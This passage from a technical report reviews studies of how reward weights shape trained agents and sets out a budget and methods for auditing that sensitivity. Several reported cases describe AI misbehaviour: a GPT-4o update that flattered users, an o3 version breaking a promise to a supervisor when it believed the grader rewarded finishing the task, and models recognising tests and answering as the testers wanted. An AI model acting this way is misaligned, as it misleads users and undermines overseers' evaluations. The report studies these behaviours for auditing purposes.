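Pan and colleagues included four misweighted rewards in their 2022 study. With one of them, a traffic reward that penalised lane changes too lightly, behaviour shifted sharply as they enlarged the neural network while keeping the reward fixed. The threshold they found was therefore a network size, and it does not show how close the reward was to a switching point.

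The study still shows that testing only small agents can miss problems with a reward. The misweighted traffic reward did no obvious harm until the network was large enough to exploit it. Another of the four misweighted rewards, in an Atari game, looked harmless as the network grew, but longer training eventually lowered the score the designers cared about.

### A length weight that barely mattered

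Some reward weights seem to have almost no effect on behaviour. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems, giving it 1 point for a correct answer and w points for keeping its response within 4,000 tokens. They tried w values of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 with both GRPO and their own algorithm, GDPO, which normalises each reward component separately before applying the weights.

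The table shows how often the trained models exceeded the length limit on AIME, a hard mathematics competition. The last two columns are for a modified reward, explained below.

| Length weight w | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.2% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 38.3% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.8% | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 51.2% | 32.8% |

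With the original reward, cutting w to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect, and only a cut to 0.25 clearly increased the number of responses that exceeded the limit. Even that increase was small. With GRPO, the number rose from about 10 responses in 480 to about 24 (16 responses to each of the 30 AIME problems in a year). Before this training, the model had exceeded the limit in 85.6% of its responses.

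Liu and colleagues attribute the weak response to writing a shorter answer being much easier than solving a hard problem. When they trained a smaller model, it earned almost the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its accuracy temporarily dropped. They argue that a model tends to maximise the easier reward unless that reward's weight is small enough to make up for the difference in difficulty.

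Rescoring two of the models shows how small that weight might have to be. The original model answered 55.4% of the AIME problems correctly and kept 14.4% of its responses within the limit. The model trained with GRPO at w = 1 answered 50.2% correctly and kept 97.9% within the limit. The first therefore averages 0.554 + 0.144w points and the second 0.502 + 0.979w, which are equal at w ≈ 0.06. At every weight in the experiment, the second model, with its shorter answers, scores much higher. The switching point may differ on the actual training problems, but a designer who wants longer answers should probably try weights well below 0.25.

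GRPO can also cancel the length weight, as it did in Arora and Zanette's experiments. Here this happens when every sampled response to a hard problem is wrong, because the rewards then differ only in their length component. Cancellation doesn't fully explain the weak response, because models trained with GDPO responded just as weakly even though GDPO preserves the ratio between the two weights when it normalises again over the whole batch of problems.

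The researchers had more success with a conditioned reward, in which the model earns the length points only if its answer is also correct.

| Answer | Original reward | Conditioned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 1 + w | 1 + w |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | w | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

Under the original reward with w = 1, a short wrong answer receives the same reward as a long correct one. Conditioning removes the reward for short wrong answers, so the model gains nothing by stopping early on a problem it cannot solve. Models trained this way exceeded the limit far more often on AIME, and lowering w increased this further. With GDPO at w = 1, accuracy was 57.7%, compared with 53.1% under the original reward.

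Liu and colleagues describe the response to the conditioned weight as steady. That fits the GRPO results, which rise at every step, but not the GDPO results on AIME, where the rate jumps from 12.3% to 31.9% as the weight falls from 1 to 0.75 and then hardly moves. The researchers report no repeated runs for this part of the study, so the jump could be a switching point or an unusual run at w = 1. Under the original reward, GDPO's rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when w dropped from 0.75 to 0.5. Lowering the length weight cannot make an optimal agent keep to the limit more often, so chance or incomplete training probably explains such small reversals.

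### Weights that push the wrong way

In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026), Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev found that giving a goal more weight could make an agent worse at it. They trained language models to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. Software scored each valid diagram from 0 to 1 on three goals: following the rules of the diagram language, being easy to read, and matching a reference diagram. Invalid diagrams received −1.

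The researchers compared equal weights with 3:1:1 weights favouring each goal in turn. They trained Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (14 billion) and tested them on 105 descriptions. The table gives the results for models first trained on example diagrams. The scores are averages over valid diagrams only.

| Model and weighting | Rules | Readability | Match | Valid diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
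| Llama, equal | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
| Llama, rules × 3 | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 82 |
| Llama, readability × 3 | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.593 | 82 |
| Llama, match × 3 | 0.801 | 0.822 | 0.564 | 38 |
| Qwen, equal | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 | 101 |
| Qwen, rules × 3 | 0.881 | 0.930 | 0.585 | 99 |
| Qwen, readability × 3 | 0.812 | 0.946 | 0.592 | 102 |
| Qwen, match × 3 | 0.816 | 0.962 | 0.548 | 92 |

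For Llama, tripling the weight on a goal lowered the score for that goal every time. For Qwen, only one of the three changes worked as intended. Extra weight on readability raised the readability score from 0.923 to 0.946, but rule-following got worse. Extra weight on matching the reference made the diagrams match it less closely, and those diagrams were the most readable of all.

Rombach and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the algorithm learns by comparing four diagrams for the same description, and if one goal dominates the reward but the diagrams barely differ on it, the comparison is mostly noise. Second, the three goals depend on the same underlying diagram, so a change made for one can damage the others.

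Rescoring the finished models shows that Llama's training on unequal weights failed to find better policies that were available, so a switching point between optimal policies cannot explain its results. If each invalid diagram counts as −1, the Llama trained with equal weights averages about 0.81 on the reward that favours rules, while the Llama trained on that reward averages about 0.32. The equal-weights Llama also scores higher on the other two unequal rewards than the models trained on them. Qwen trained with extra weight on readability does beat its equal-weights version on that reward, by about 0.80 to 0.77.

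The study also contains an accidental test of how much results vary by chance. Two of its reward functions are mathematically identical, with equal weights and the same penalty, but run through separately written code. Llama models trained on them from the same starting point differed by 0.059 in rule-following, more than the 0.052 drop Rombach and colleagues found when they tripled the weight on readability. When Llama started without the example diagrams, the identical rewards gave scores of 0.839 and 0.664, although the first score averages only 39 valid diagrams and the second 88. Qwen's scores under the two rewards differed by no more than 0.02 for either starting point.

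The drop of 0.264 under the rules weighting is larger than either of Llama's gaps, but it may still be partly due to chance. The collapsed model scored 0.662, 0.884 and 0.551 on the three goals. The Llama model trained on equal weights without the examples scored 0.664 for rule-following, and 0.885 and 0.546 on the other two goals, so the two models seem to have ended up behaving similarly. If training sometimes produces this pattern of scores whatever the weights, a single run is not enough to show that the 3:1:1 weighting caused the drop.

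The researchers' statistical tests compared diagrams, not training runs, so a very small p-value establishes that two particular models differ but not that the reward weights caused the difference. The tests also found a significant difference between the two Llamas trained on identical rewards. Attributing a difference to the weights would require training several models on each reward. The study reports one run per reward and starting point, which already required 24 trained models.

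Changing the starting point could reverse the effect of a weighting. Among the Llama models that had not seen the examples, the one trained with extra weight on matching the reference scored 0.867, 0.935 and 0.588, with 93 valid diagrams. It beat the model trained on the decomposed version of the equal-weights reward on every measure. Rombach and colleagues recommend equal weights as a default, but this result suggests that their advice applies only to some starting points.

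When the researchers changed the penalty for invalid diagrams from −1 to 0, Qwen unexpectedly learned to use one simple template for almost every description. Its rule-following score fell to 0.750, with a standard deviation of only 0.002, while readability rose to 0.964. It did not produce more invalid diagrams, probably because valid ones still earned a reward above 0. The same change had no significant effect on Llama.

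### Rewards that suit only one learner

Designers usually tune a reward with one algorithm, and that reward may not work with another. Booth and colleagues call this reward overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that fits its training data too closely. A reward is overfitted to one learning set-up (the algorithm, its settings and the environment) if some other reward does worse in that set-up but better across a wider range of set-ups. They judge performance by a measure of task success that is separate from the reward.

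The researchers tested the idea in a grid world where the agent should spend as little time hungry as possible. The agent can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty, and it becomes thirsty at random. A reward function assigns one number to each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, which amounts to four reward components with four weights. The researchers excluded settings that obviously rewarded the wrong behaviour, which left 5,196.

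The researchers trained agents on these rewards with different discount factors, learning rates and algorithms, usually ten agents for each combination. Some rewards worked well in one set-up and badly in another. When they ranked the rewards by how well agents performed, the rankings from different set-ups were largely uncorrelated. A map of good and bad weights made with one algorithm could therefore mislead someone using another.

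Two features of the experiment may exaggerate the problem. The researchers counted success throughout training, so a reward could rank low because agents learned from it slowly, even if they ended up behaving well. Some of their changes to the discount factor were also large. A reward ten steps away keeps 90% of its value at γ = 0.99 but only 0.1% at γ = 0.5, so changing γ this much can change the optimal policy.

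Overfitting also appeared when people did the tuning. Booth and colleagues asked 30 expert practitioners to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward for the same kind of grid world. Of these, 68% overfitted their reward to the algorithm and settings they chose, and 53% wrote a reward whose optimal policy did not do the task as intended. Such a mistake can go unnoticed if the agent has not reached the optimal policy, and may then show up when a better algorithm is used.

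Liu and colleagues found that how often a language model followed a required format depended heavily on the training algorithm. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to use software tools, with one reward component for correct tool calls and another for following the format. On a standard test, the model used the correct format 76% of the time when trained with GRPO and 81% when trained with GDPO. When they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation and left the reward unchanged, the figure was 0%. These are averages over five runs, so a single unlucky seed does not explain the difference. A designer who saw only the 0% might have concluded that the format component needed a larger weight.

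### A product update with several changes at once

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the updated model was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) is the company's own account.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and introduced newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believed the changes had weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

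If that is right, the case resembles the night-driving robot, where the two weights produced the behaviour only in combination. But OpenAI did not publish the weights or a set of models trained with each combination of changes, so outsiders cannot separate the effect of the new reward from the effects of the other changes. They also don't know how large the combined change was, so the episode does not show that behaviour jumped.

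OpenAI's sycophantic model update is better evidence about the choice of behaviour measure. The company's standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, but its pre-release evaluations did not specifically track sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway.

### Why the findings differ

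How much the results change depends surprisingly little on the width of the range tested, and more on whether that range includes a switching point. Selder and colleagues changed the distance weight a hundredfold with little effect on success, while Rombach and colleagues changed the ratio between weights threefold and got very different models. In the arm study, the agents' behaviour would have looked insensitive to the bonus weight if the lowest weight tested had been 0.5, but highly sensitive to it if the researchers had tested only weights from 0.1 to 1.

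How much the goals conflict probably matters too. For the simulated arm, the distance term and the bonus both reward moving towards the button, so the agent can do well on both under many weightings. The effort term penalises movement, and changes in its weight affected the agents much more. On the mathematics problems, the model could shorten its answers with little loss of accuracy, so shorter answers earned more reward under a wide range of length weights.

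Some of the disagreement comes from how behaviour was measured. A success rate of 100% cannot rise, and a press with the back of the hand still counts as a success. Similarly, Mone and colleagues' simulated Hopper moved in quite different ways under policies with similar returns. An average can also leave out failures. The Llama trained to match the reference diagrams scored 0.564 on that goal, not far below the equal-weights model's 0.594, but only 38 of its 105 diagrams were valid.

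The studies differ most in the number of repeated runs. Booth and colleagues normally trained ten agents per setting, and Selder and colleagues up to seven. The studies by Xu and by Rombach and colleagues, which make the strongest claims that language models are sensitive to small or moderate reward changes, report one run per reward. Large models are expensive to train, and these conclusions may be right, since a real effect can show up in a single run. But the two Llamas trained on identical rewards make it hard to rely on any one comparison.

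None of these researchers trained more agents at weights between two neighbouring values that had produced different behaviour. Even where the difference is real, behaviour could therefore change rapidly but continuously between those values instead of jumping.

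## Designing an audit that can be afforded

An auditor has to train 3,500 policies to estimate Sobol indices for five free reward weights with 500 rows in each sampling table. At 12 hours each, that takes 42,000 hours, or nearly five years on one machine, and running every setting with five seeds would take 24 years. The same design is practical with fast simulations. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) reports over 4.3 million training runs on simulated robots in about 4.5 years of GPU time, or roughly half a minute per run. At that rate, 3,500 policies would take about 32 hours. An auditor whose runs take 12 hours needs a design that concentrates them on the reward weights where behaviour changes.

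### Spending the runs in stages

Before training anything, the auditor should set the behaviour measures, any cut-offs and the range of each weight. The table gives a possible budget for five free weights, assuming screening finds six changes worth following up.

| Stage | Runs | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ten seeds at the designer's own weights | 10 | 120 |
| Morris screening along ten paths | 60 | 720 |
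| Four more seeds at both ends of six steps that changed behaviour | 48 | 576 |
| Nine halvings of each of those six steps | 54 | 648 |
| Ten more seeds on each side of the six switches | 120 | 1,440 |
| Total | 292 | 3,504 |

The runs at the designer's own weights show how much behaviour varies by chance, and so how large a change must be to deserve attention. When behaviour changes during a screening step, there may be a switch between the two settings, or the difference may come from the seeds. Running extra seeds at both settings helps the auditor tell which before using another 29 runs to locate and check a switch that may not exist.

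This budget is about 8% of the 42,000 hours that the full design needs. On ten machines, it takes two weeks instead of 25. However, the auditor doesn't get reliable Sobol indices and learns little about the parts of weight space that the ten paths missed.

### Locating switches by halving

Suppose behaviour switches once as a reward weight moves through a range 10 units wide. A grid needs about 1,000 policies to locate the switch to within 0.01. Repeatedly halving the range needs ten, plus one at each end to start, because 10/2¹⁰ is just under 0.01.

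The search is harder when there are several switches. The delivery robot is fast at w = 0, careful at w = 5 and parked at w = 10. An auditor who searched only the half with the larger change in deliveries would find the switch at w = 7 and miss the one at w = 1. When behaviour at the midpoint differs from behaviour at both ends, the auditor should search both halves, which takes roughly ten runs per switch.

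The auditor can shorten the search by using the policies' recorded results. The fast robot scores 10 − 4w and the parked one scores 0, so they tie at w = 2.5. Training at that weight produces the careful robot, which outscores both. The careful robot ties with the fast one at w = 1 and with the parked one at w = 7. If runs at those two weights produce nothing better, the auditor has located both switches with five runs in total. The optimistic linear support algorithm works this way. It requires training that reaches the optimum and accurate averages. If the measured difference in deliveries between the fast and careful robots is off by 0.3, the estimated switch moves by 0.1.

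Halving cannot start if the agent's behaviour looks the same at both ends of the range. When the same policy is optimal at both ends, convexity rules out a switch between them, but two different policies can look the same on one measure. If only the careful robot passes the school, an auditor who records only whether the robot passes it will get the same result at w = 0 and w = 10 and miss both switches. Using several measures, and training at five or ten spaced settings before halving, reduces this risk.

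A misleading run is most harmful early in the search, when it can make the auditor discard the half that contains the switch. If one run in ten gives the wrong behaviour, taking the majority of three runs cuts the error rate to under 3%. Halving stops being useful close to the switch. In an earlier example, the share of runs that produced careful driving rose from 10% at w = 0.9 to 90% at w = 1.1. Six halvings are enough to narrow the original range to that interval's width, and the auditor should then use the remaining runs to estimate the share at several weights inside the interval.

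### Separating the effect of the weight from that of the seed

The same example shows how to divide the variation in behaviour between the weight and the seed. Suppose the auditor trains many robots at w = 0.9, 1 and 1.1, and 10%, 50% and 90% of them, respectively, turn out careful. The variance in deliveries among robots trained at the same weight is then 0.81, 2.25 and 0.81, which averages 1.29. The mean deliveries at the three weights are 9.7, 8.5 and 7.3, and the variance of those means is 0.96. The weight therefore accounts for 0.96/(0.96 + 1.29), or 43%, of the total variance, and the seed for the other 57%.

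With only a few seeds per setting, the means also vary by chance, which exaggerates the effect of the weight. The auditor can correct for this:

variance due to the weight ≈ variance of the setting means − (average variance within settings)/n

Here n is the number of seeds per setting. With five seeds, the correction in the example is 1.29/5, or about 0.26. An auditor with only one run per setting cannot calculate this correction, which is why the two Llama models trained on identical rewards were so useful.

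Like Sobol indices, these variance shares do not show whether behaviour shifts gradually or switches. If it shifts gradually, the runs at each weight cluster around a single value that moves as the weight changes. If it switches, the runs form two groups that stay in place while their sizes change. The auditor can plot every run and then use Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far the results are from the closest single-peaked distribution. If the second group makes up 10% of runs, a sample of ten has a 35% chance of missing it entirely, and the auditor needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

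The auditor also has to check that the sizes of the groups depend on the weight. Suppose four of five runs are careful on one side of a suspected switch and one of five on the other. If the weight had no effect, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 21% of the time. With eight of ten and two of ten, the chance falls to about 2%. Fewer runs are enough further from the switch, where the split should be cleaner. With four new runs at each end of a screening step, the chance is about 3% if all four are careful at one end and none are at the other. This test should exclude the original pair of runs, because the auditor picked the step based on the difference between them.

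### A sensitivity score from research on tuning

Adkins and colleagues studied hyperparameters, the settings of a training algorithm, such as how far it adjusts the network at each update. They call an algorithm sensitive if it needs different settings in different environments to perform well. They first rescale the results in each environment so that the 5th percentile becomes 0 and the 95th becomes 1. The score is then

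sensitivity = average of the best result in each environment − best average result of any single setting

Suppose one setting scores 0.9 and 0.3 in two environments and another scores 0.5 and 0.8. Tuning for each environment gives an average of 0.85, and the better single setting averages 0.65, so the sensitivity is the difference, 0.20.

They applied this score to PPO, a widely used training algorithm, and six of its variants, testing 625 settings on five simulated robots with 200 runs of each combination. Three variants that normalise the training signal performed better when tuned, but were also more sensitive. A second measure counts how many hyperparameters need tuning in each environment to reach 95% of the best performance.

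An auditor can adapt the score to reward weights by using defensible weightings in place of environments and policies in place of settings. The adapted score is the smallest average regret that any single policy achieves across the weightings. In the delivery robot example, with w at 0.5, 2 and 8, the careful robot has the smallest average regret, 0.83.

Like other measures based on regret, however, this score does not measure how differently the policies behave. With weightings of 0.9 and 1.1, it is only 0.15, although the best policies differ by three deliveries a day. The original score has the same limitation. It also penalises slow learning as well as poor final behaviour, because it uses the average return over the whole of training. It averages over seeds too, although Adkins and colleagues note that results often have several peaks. They excluded settings at which training diverged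 more than 10% of the time, and averaged only the non-diverging runs at the rest. That is reasonable when comparing algorithms, but an auditor would want to know where training fails.

The score also depends on which cases it includes. Adkins and colleagues warn that someone could make an algorithm look less sensitive by adding easy environments. An auditor could do the same by adding weightings that all favour one policy. Adkins and colleagues checked their results by removing environments one at a time, and an auditor could do this with weightings.

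### One network that takes the weights as input

A designer can train one network that receives the reward weights as an extra input, with new random weights in each episode, instead of training a separate policy for each weighting. The auditor can then change the weights and observe how the agent's behaviour changes, without further training.

In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) found in three games that agents may not respond as intended to changes in the goals' weights. They trained 30 agents per game and algorithm, selected the best runs, and tested them with 30 weightings. For each goal, they calculated the rank correlation between its weight and the return the agent earned on it. A correlation of 1 means that more weight always came with more return, and 0 means no consistent relationship.

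| Game | Correlation for each of three goals |
|---|---|
| Tetris | 0.87, 0.73, 0.70 |
| Battle arena | 0.74, 0.52, 0.06 |
| Snake | 0.96, −0.16, −0.66 |

In Tetris, the agent responded well to changes in the weights. When the researchers changed them mid-game to reward only rotation, it soon began rotating pieces much more often. In the battle arena, the agent's return from attacking towers hardly depended on the weight for towers. In Snake, the return on the corpse goal tended to fall as its weight rose. Standard metrics did not reveal these problems, and some rated an agent that ignored the weights above the one that used them.

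A negative correlation is a warning sign, though it does not prove that training failed. Raising one weight alone cannot make an optimal agent do worse on that goal, but the 30 weightings changed all the weights together. Rank correlation also cannot distinguish a gradual response from a jump that preserves the order of the returns.

Using such a network in place of separately trained agents introduces another error. A network's output usually changes continuously with its inputs, so near w = 1 the agent may blend fast and careful driving where separate agents would do one or the other. An auditor can use the network to choose weightings for full training runs, but should not treat its smooth response as evidence that separately trained agents would not switch abruptly. If the designer plans to deploy the network itself, however, the auditor should audit it directly.

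### Merging trained models

In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) start from one pre-trained model, train a copy on each reward component, and average the copies' parameters. Varying the proportions in the average gives a continuous range of models, so with two components, two training runs can replace a whole series. They justify this partly on the grounds that a small change in preferences can change the solution a lot, so retraining would need a fine grid of preferences.

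For a 7-billion-parameter language model that wrote summaries, the merged models achieved trade-offs close to those of models trained separately on each weighting, though slightly worse on news articles and slightly better on Reddit posts. The method needs a good shared starting point, and Rame and colleagues say it fails for models trained from scratch. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) warns that a merged model can do poorly on every goal if the original models differ too much. *Bone Soups* (2025) reports that merging models trained on single rewards does not consistently come close to the best model for the combined reward, and proposes training the models to be merged on mixtures of the rewards.

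The main problem for an auditor is that merging can replace a jump in behaviour with a smooth path. Averaging a fast robot with a careful one might produce a policy like the compromise D, which no value of w selects.

However, a merged model can show that an apparent jump is not real. At w = 1, the fast and careful robots both score 6. If a merged robot made 8.8 deliveries and broke 2.5 parcels, it would score 6.3, so the best policy could not jump straight from fast to careful. Rame and colleagues' merged models usually scored above the straight line between the two models they combined, which suggests that fine-tuned models can sometimes move gradually between goals. A merged model that scores below 6 would be inconclusive, because ordinary training might find a better compromise.

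### Surrogates and local probes

Surrogates such as the polynomials fitted to GFlowNets can also smooth over a jump. Suppose the auditor trains delivery robots at w = 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, and they make 10, 10, 7 and 7 deliveries. A straight-line fit predicts a drop of only 0.05 between w = 0.99 and w = 1.01, where the true drop is 3. A decision tree, which divides the range at a threshold, would predict the jump correctly, but it would also predict jumps if deliveries fell gradually. Because the choice of surrogate partly determines whether the auditor finds a jump, a surrogate is best used to suggest where to train the next agent.

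Susceptibilities, which come from physics, estimate how a system responds to an infinitesimal change. *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) adapts them to agents, building on the theory in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026). The method uses a probability distribution over networks near the trained one, in which networks with lower regret are more probable. A slight change in the task would shift this distribution, and the susceptibility is the rate at which the average of a chosen quantity would change as a result. The analyst can calculate this rate from samples of the original distribution, without retraining.

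Their definition allows changes to the reward, but in their experiments they changed only the starting positions in an 11-by-11 grid where a mouse looks for cheese. The method identified positions that mattered for training. Removing one small group of them cut the share of agents that learned to find the cheese, wherever it was in the grid, from 91% to 67%, while removing a similar control group left it at 89%.

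A susceptibility is a slope at one point, so it can be small even when the agent's behaviour switches nearby. Suppose the delivery robot uses the earlier randomness formula, with a temperature of 0.1, to choose between fast and careful driving. Raising w by 0.01 increases the chance of careful driving by about 7.5 percentage points at w = 1, but by only 0.00001 points at w = 0.5. *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) found that susceptibility peaks where a statistical model fluctuates between competing configurations. A high value might therefore warn of a nearby switch, although the study did not involve agents or rewards.

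Susceptibilities also describe the neighbourhood of a single trained network. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out that the version for changes in training data does not show whether independent runs would respond alike. In the mouse grid, many agents represented one or two directions differently even when training treated all directions equally, and those directions varied with the seed. Late in training, susceptibilities shrank about sevenfold while the agents' behaviour hardly changed. The quantity in those experiments measured the complexity of parts of the network, and an auditor would need one tied to behaviour, such as the probability of an action. Even then, estimating it takes many simulated episodes, and the theory does not cover most environments with random outcomes.

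### Changing what a model believes about its reward

Language models allow another kind of experiment, because they can learn facts about how developers score them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believed about their grader, the automated process that scores their answers during training. They fine-tuned each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, that described what the grader rewards but did not show any model acting on that information.

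Each experiment used two copies of a model. One copy learned that the grader preferred one behaviour and that another party, such as users or the company's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The preferences need to conflict because a model that learns only that the grader likes a coding style might infer that users like it too, and adopt it to please them. If the model still follows the grader when users want the opposite, a motive to please users can't explain its behaviour.

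The main subjects were four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned 36 copies of each to test preferences about coding style. They also tested an early and a late version on a task in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool but needs it to finish the job. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and leadership wanted honesty, and 9% when it had learned the reverse. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

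This experiment measures sensitivity to the reward a model believes is in use, whereas a retraining audit measures sensitivity to the reward used in training. A model can be sensitive to one and not the other. The delivery robot's network has no beliefs about w, so documents could not affect it, but retraining it with w on the other side of 1 would change how it drives. The late o3 version changed its behaviour without being retrained on a new reward. The documents also described which behaviour the grader preferred without giving a numerical weight, so the results cannot show at what weight the behaviour would switch.

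The experiment still matters for auditing language models because a model that adapts to what it believes the grader wants may also adapt to the audit. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognised a test and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted. If this happens in a retraining audit, policies trained on different weights may look alike there and behave differently elsewhere.

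Højmark and colleagues had to revise the documents and the training recipe many times, so a null result on a new model could mean that training failed to instil the beliefs. The trend across versions comes from one training run. Still, the method usually identified the right party in models deliberately trained to please the grader, users or leadership, though results were weaker for models trained to please users.

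### What the report should contain

An audit report should let a reader repeat the search and see where it stopped. The table illustrates the main entries for the delivery robot, using invented results.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Ranges | Delivery weight fixed at 1; breakage weight from 0.1 to 10, covering the values that three groups defended; noise weight from 0 to 2 |
| Held constant | Training algorithm, length of training, discount factor, street map |
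| Behaviour measures | Daily deliveries, breakages and speed near the school, all chosen before training |
| Seeds | Ten at the designer's weights and ten on each side of every switch, with every run plotted |
| Switches found | Fast to careful between 0.9 and 1.1, where the careful share rises from 1 in 10 to 9 in 10; careful to parked between 6.9 and 7.1 |
| Disagreements | Shopkeepers' weight of 0.5 calls for fast driving and residents' weight of 2 for careful driving |
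| Not searched | Other cities, other forms of the breakage penalty, goals missing from the reward |

If the auditor used a merged model or another substitute, the report should identify which results depend on it and how many full training runs the auditor used to check them. It should also list the training runs that failed.

The auditor can quantify part of what the search may have missed. If 60 independent random weightings reveal no night driving, the auditor can be 95% confident that it occurs in less than about 5% of the range, provided that each run reliably shows what its weighting produces. The 60 settings in Morris screening support a weaker claim, because settings on the same path are not independent. Counting only the ten random starting points raises the limit to 26%.
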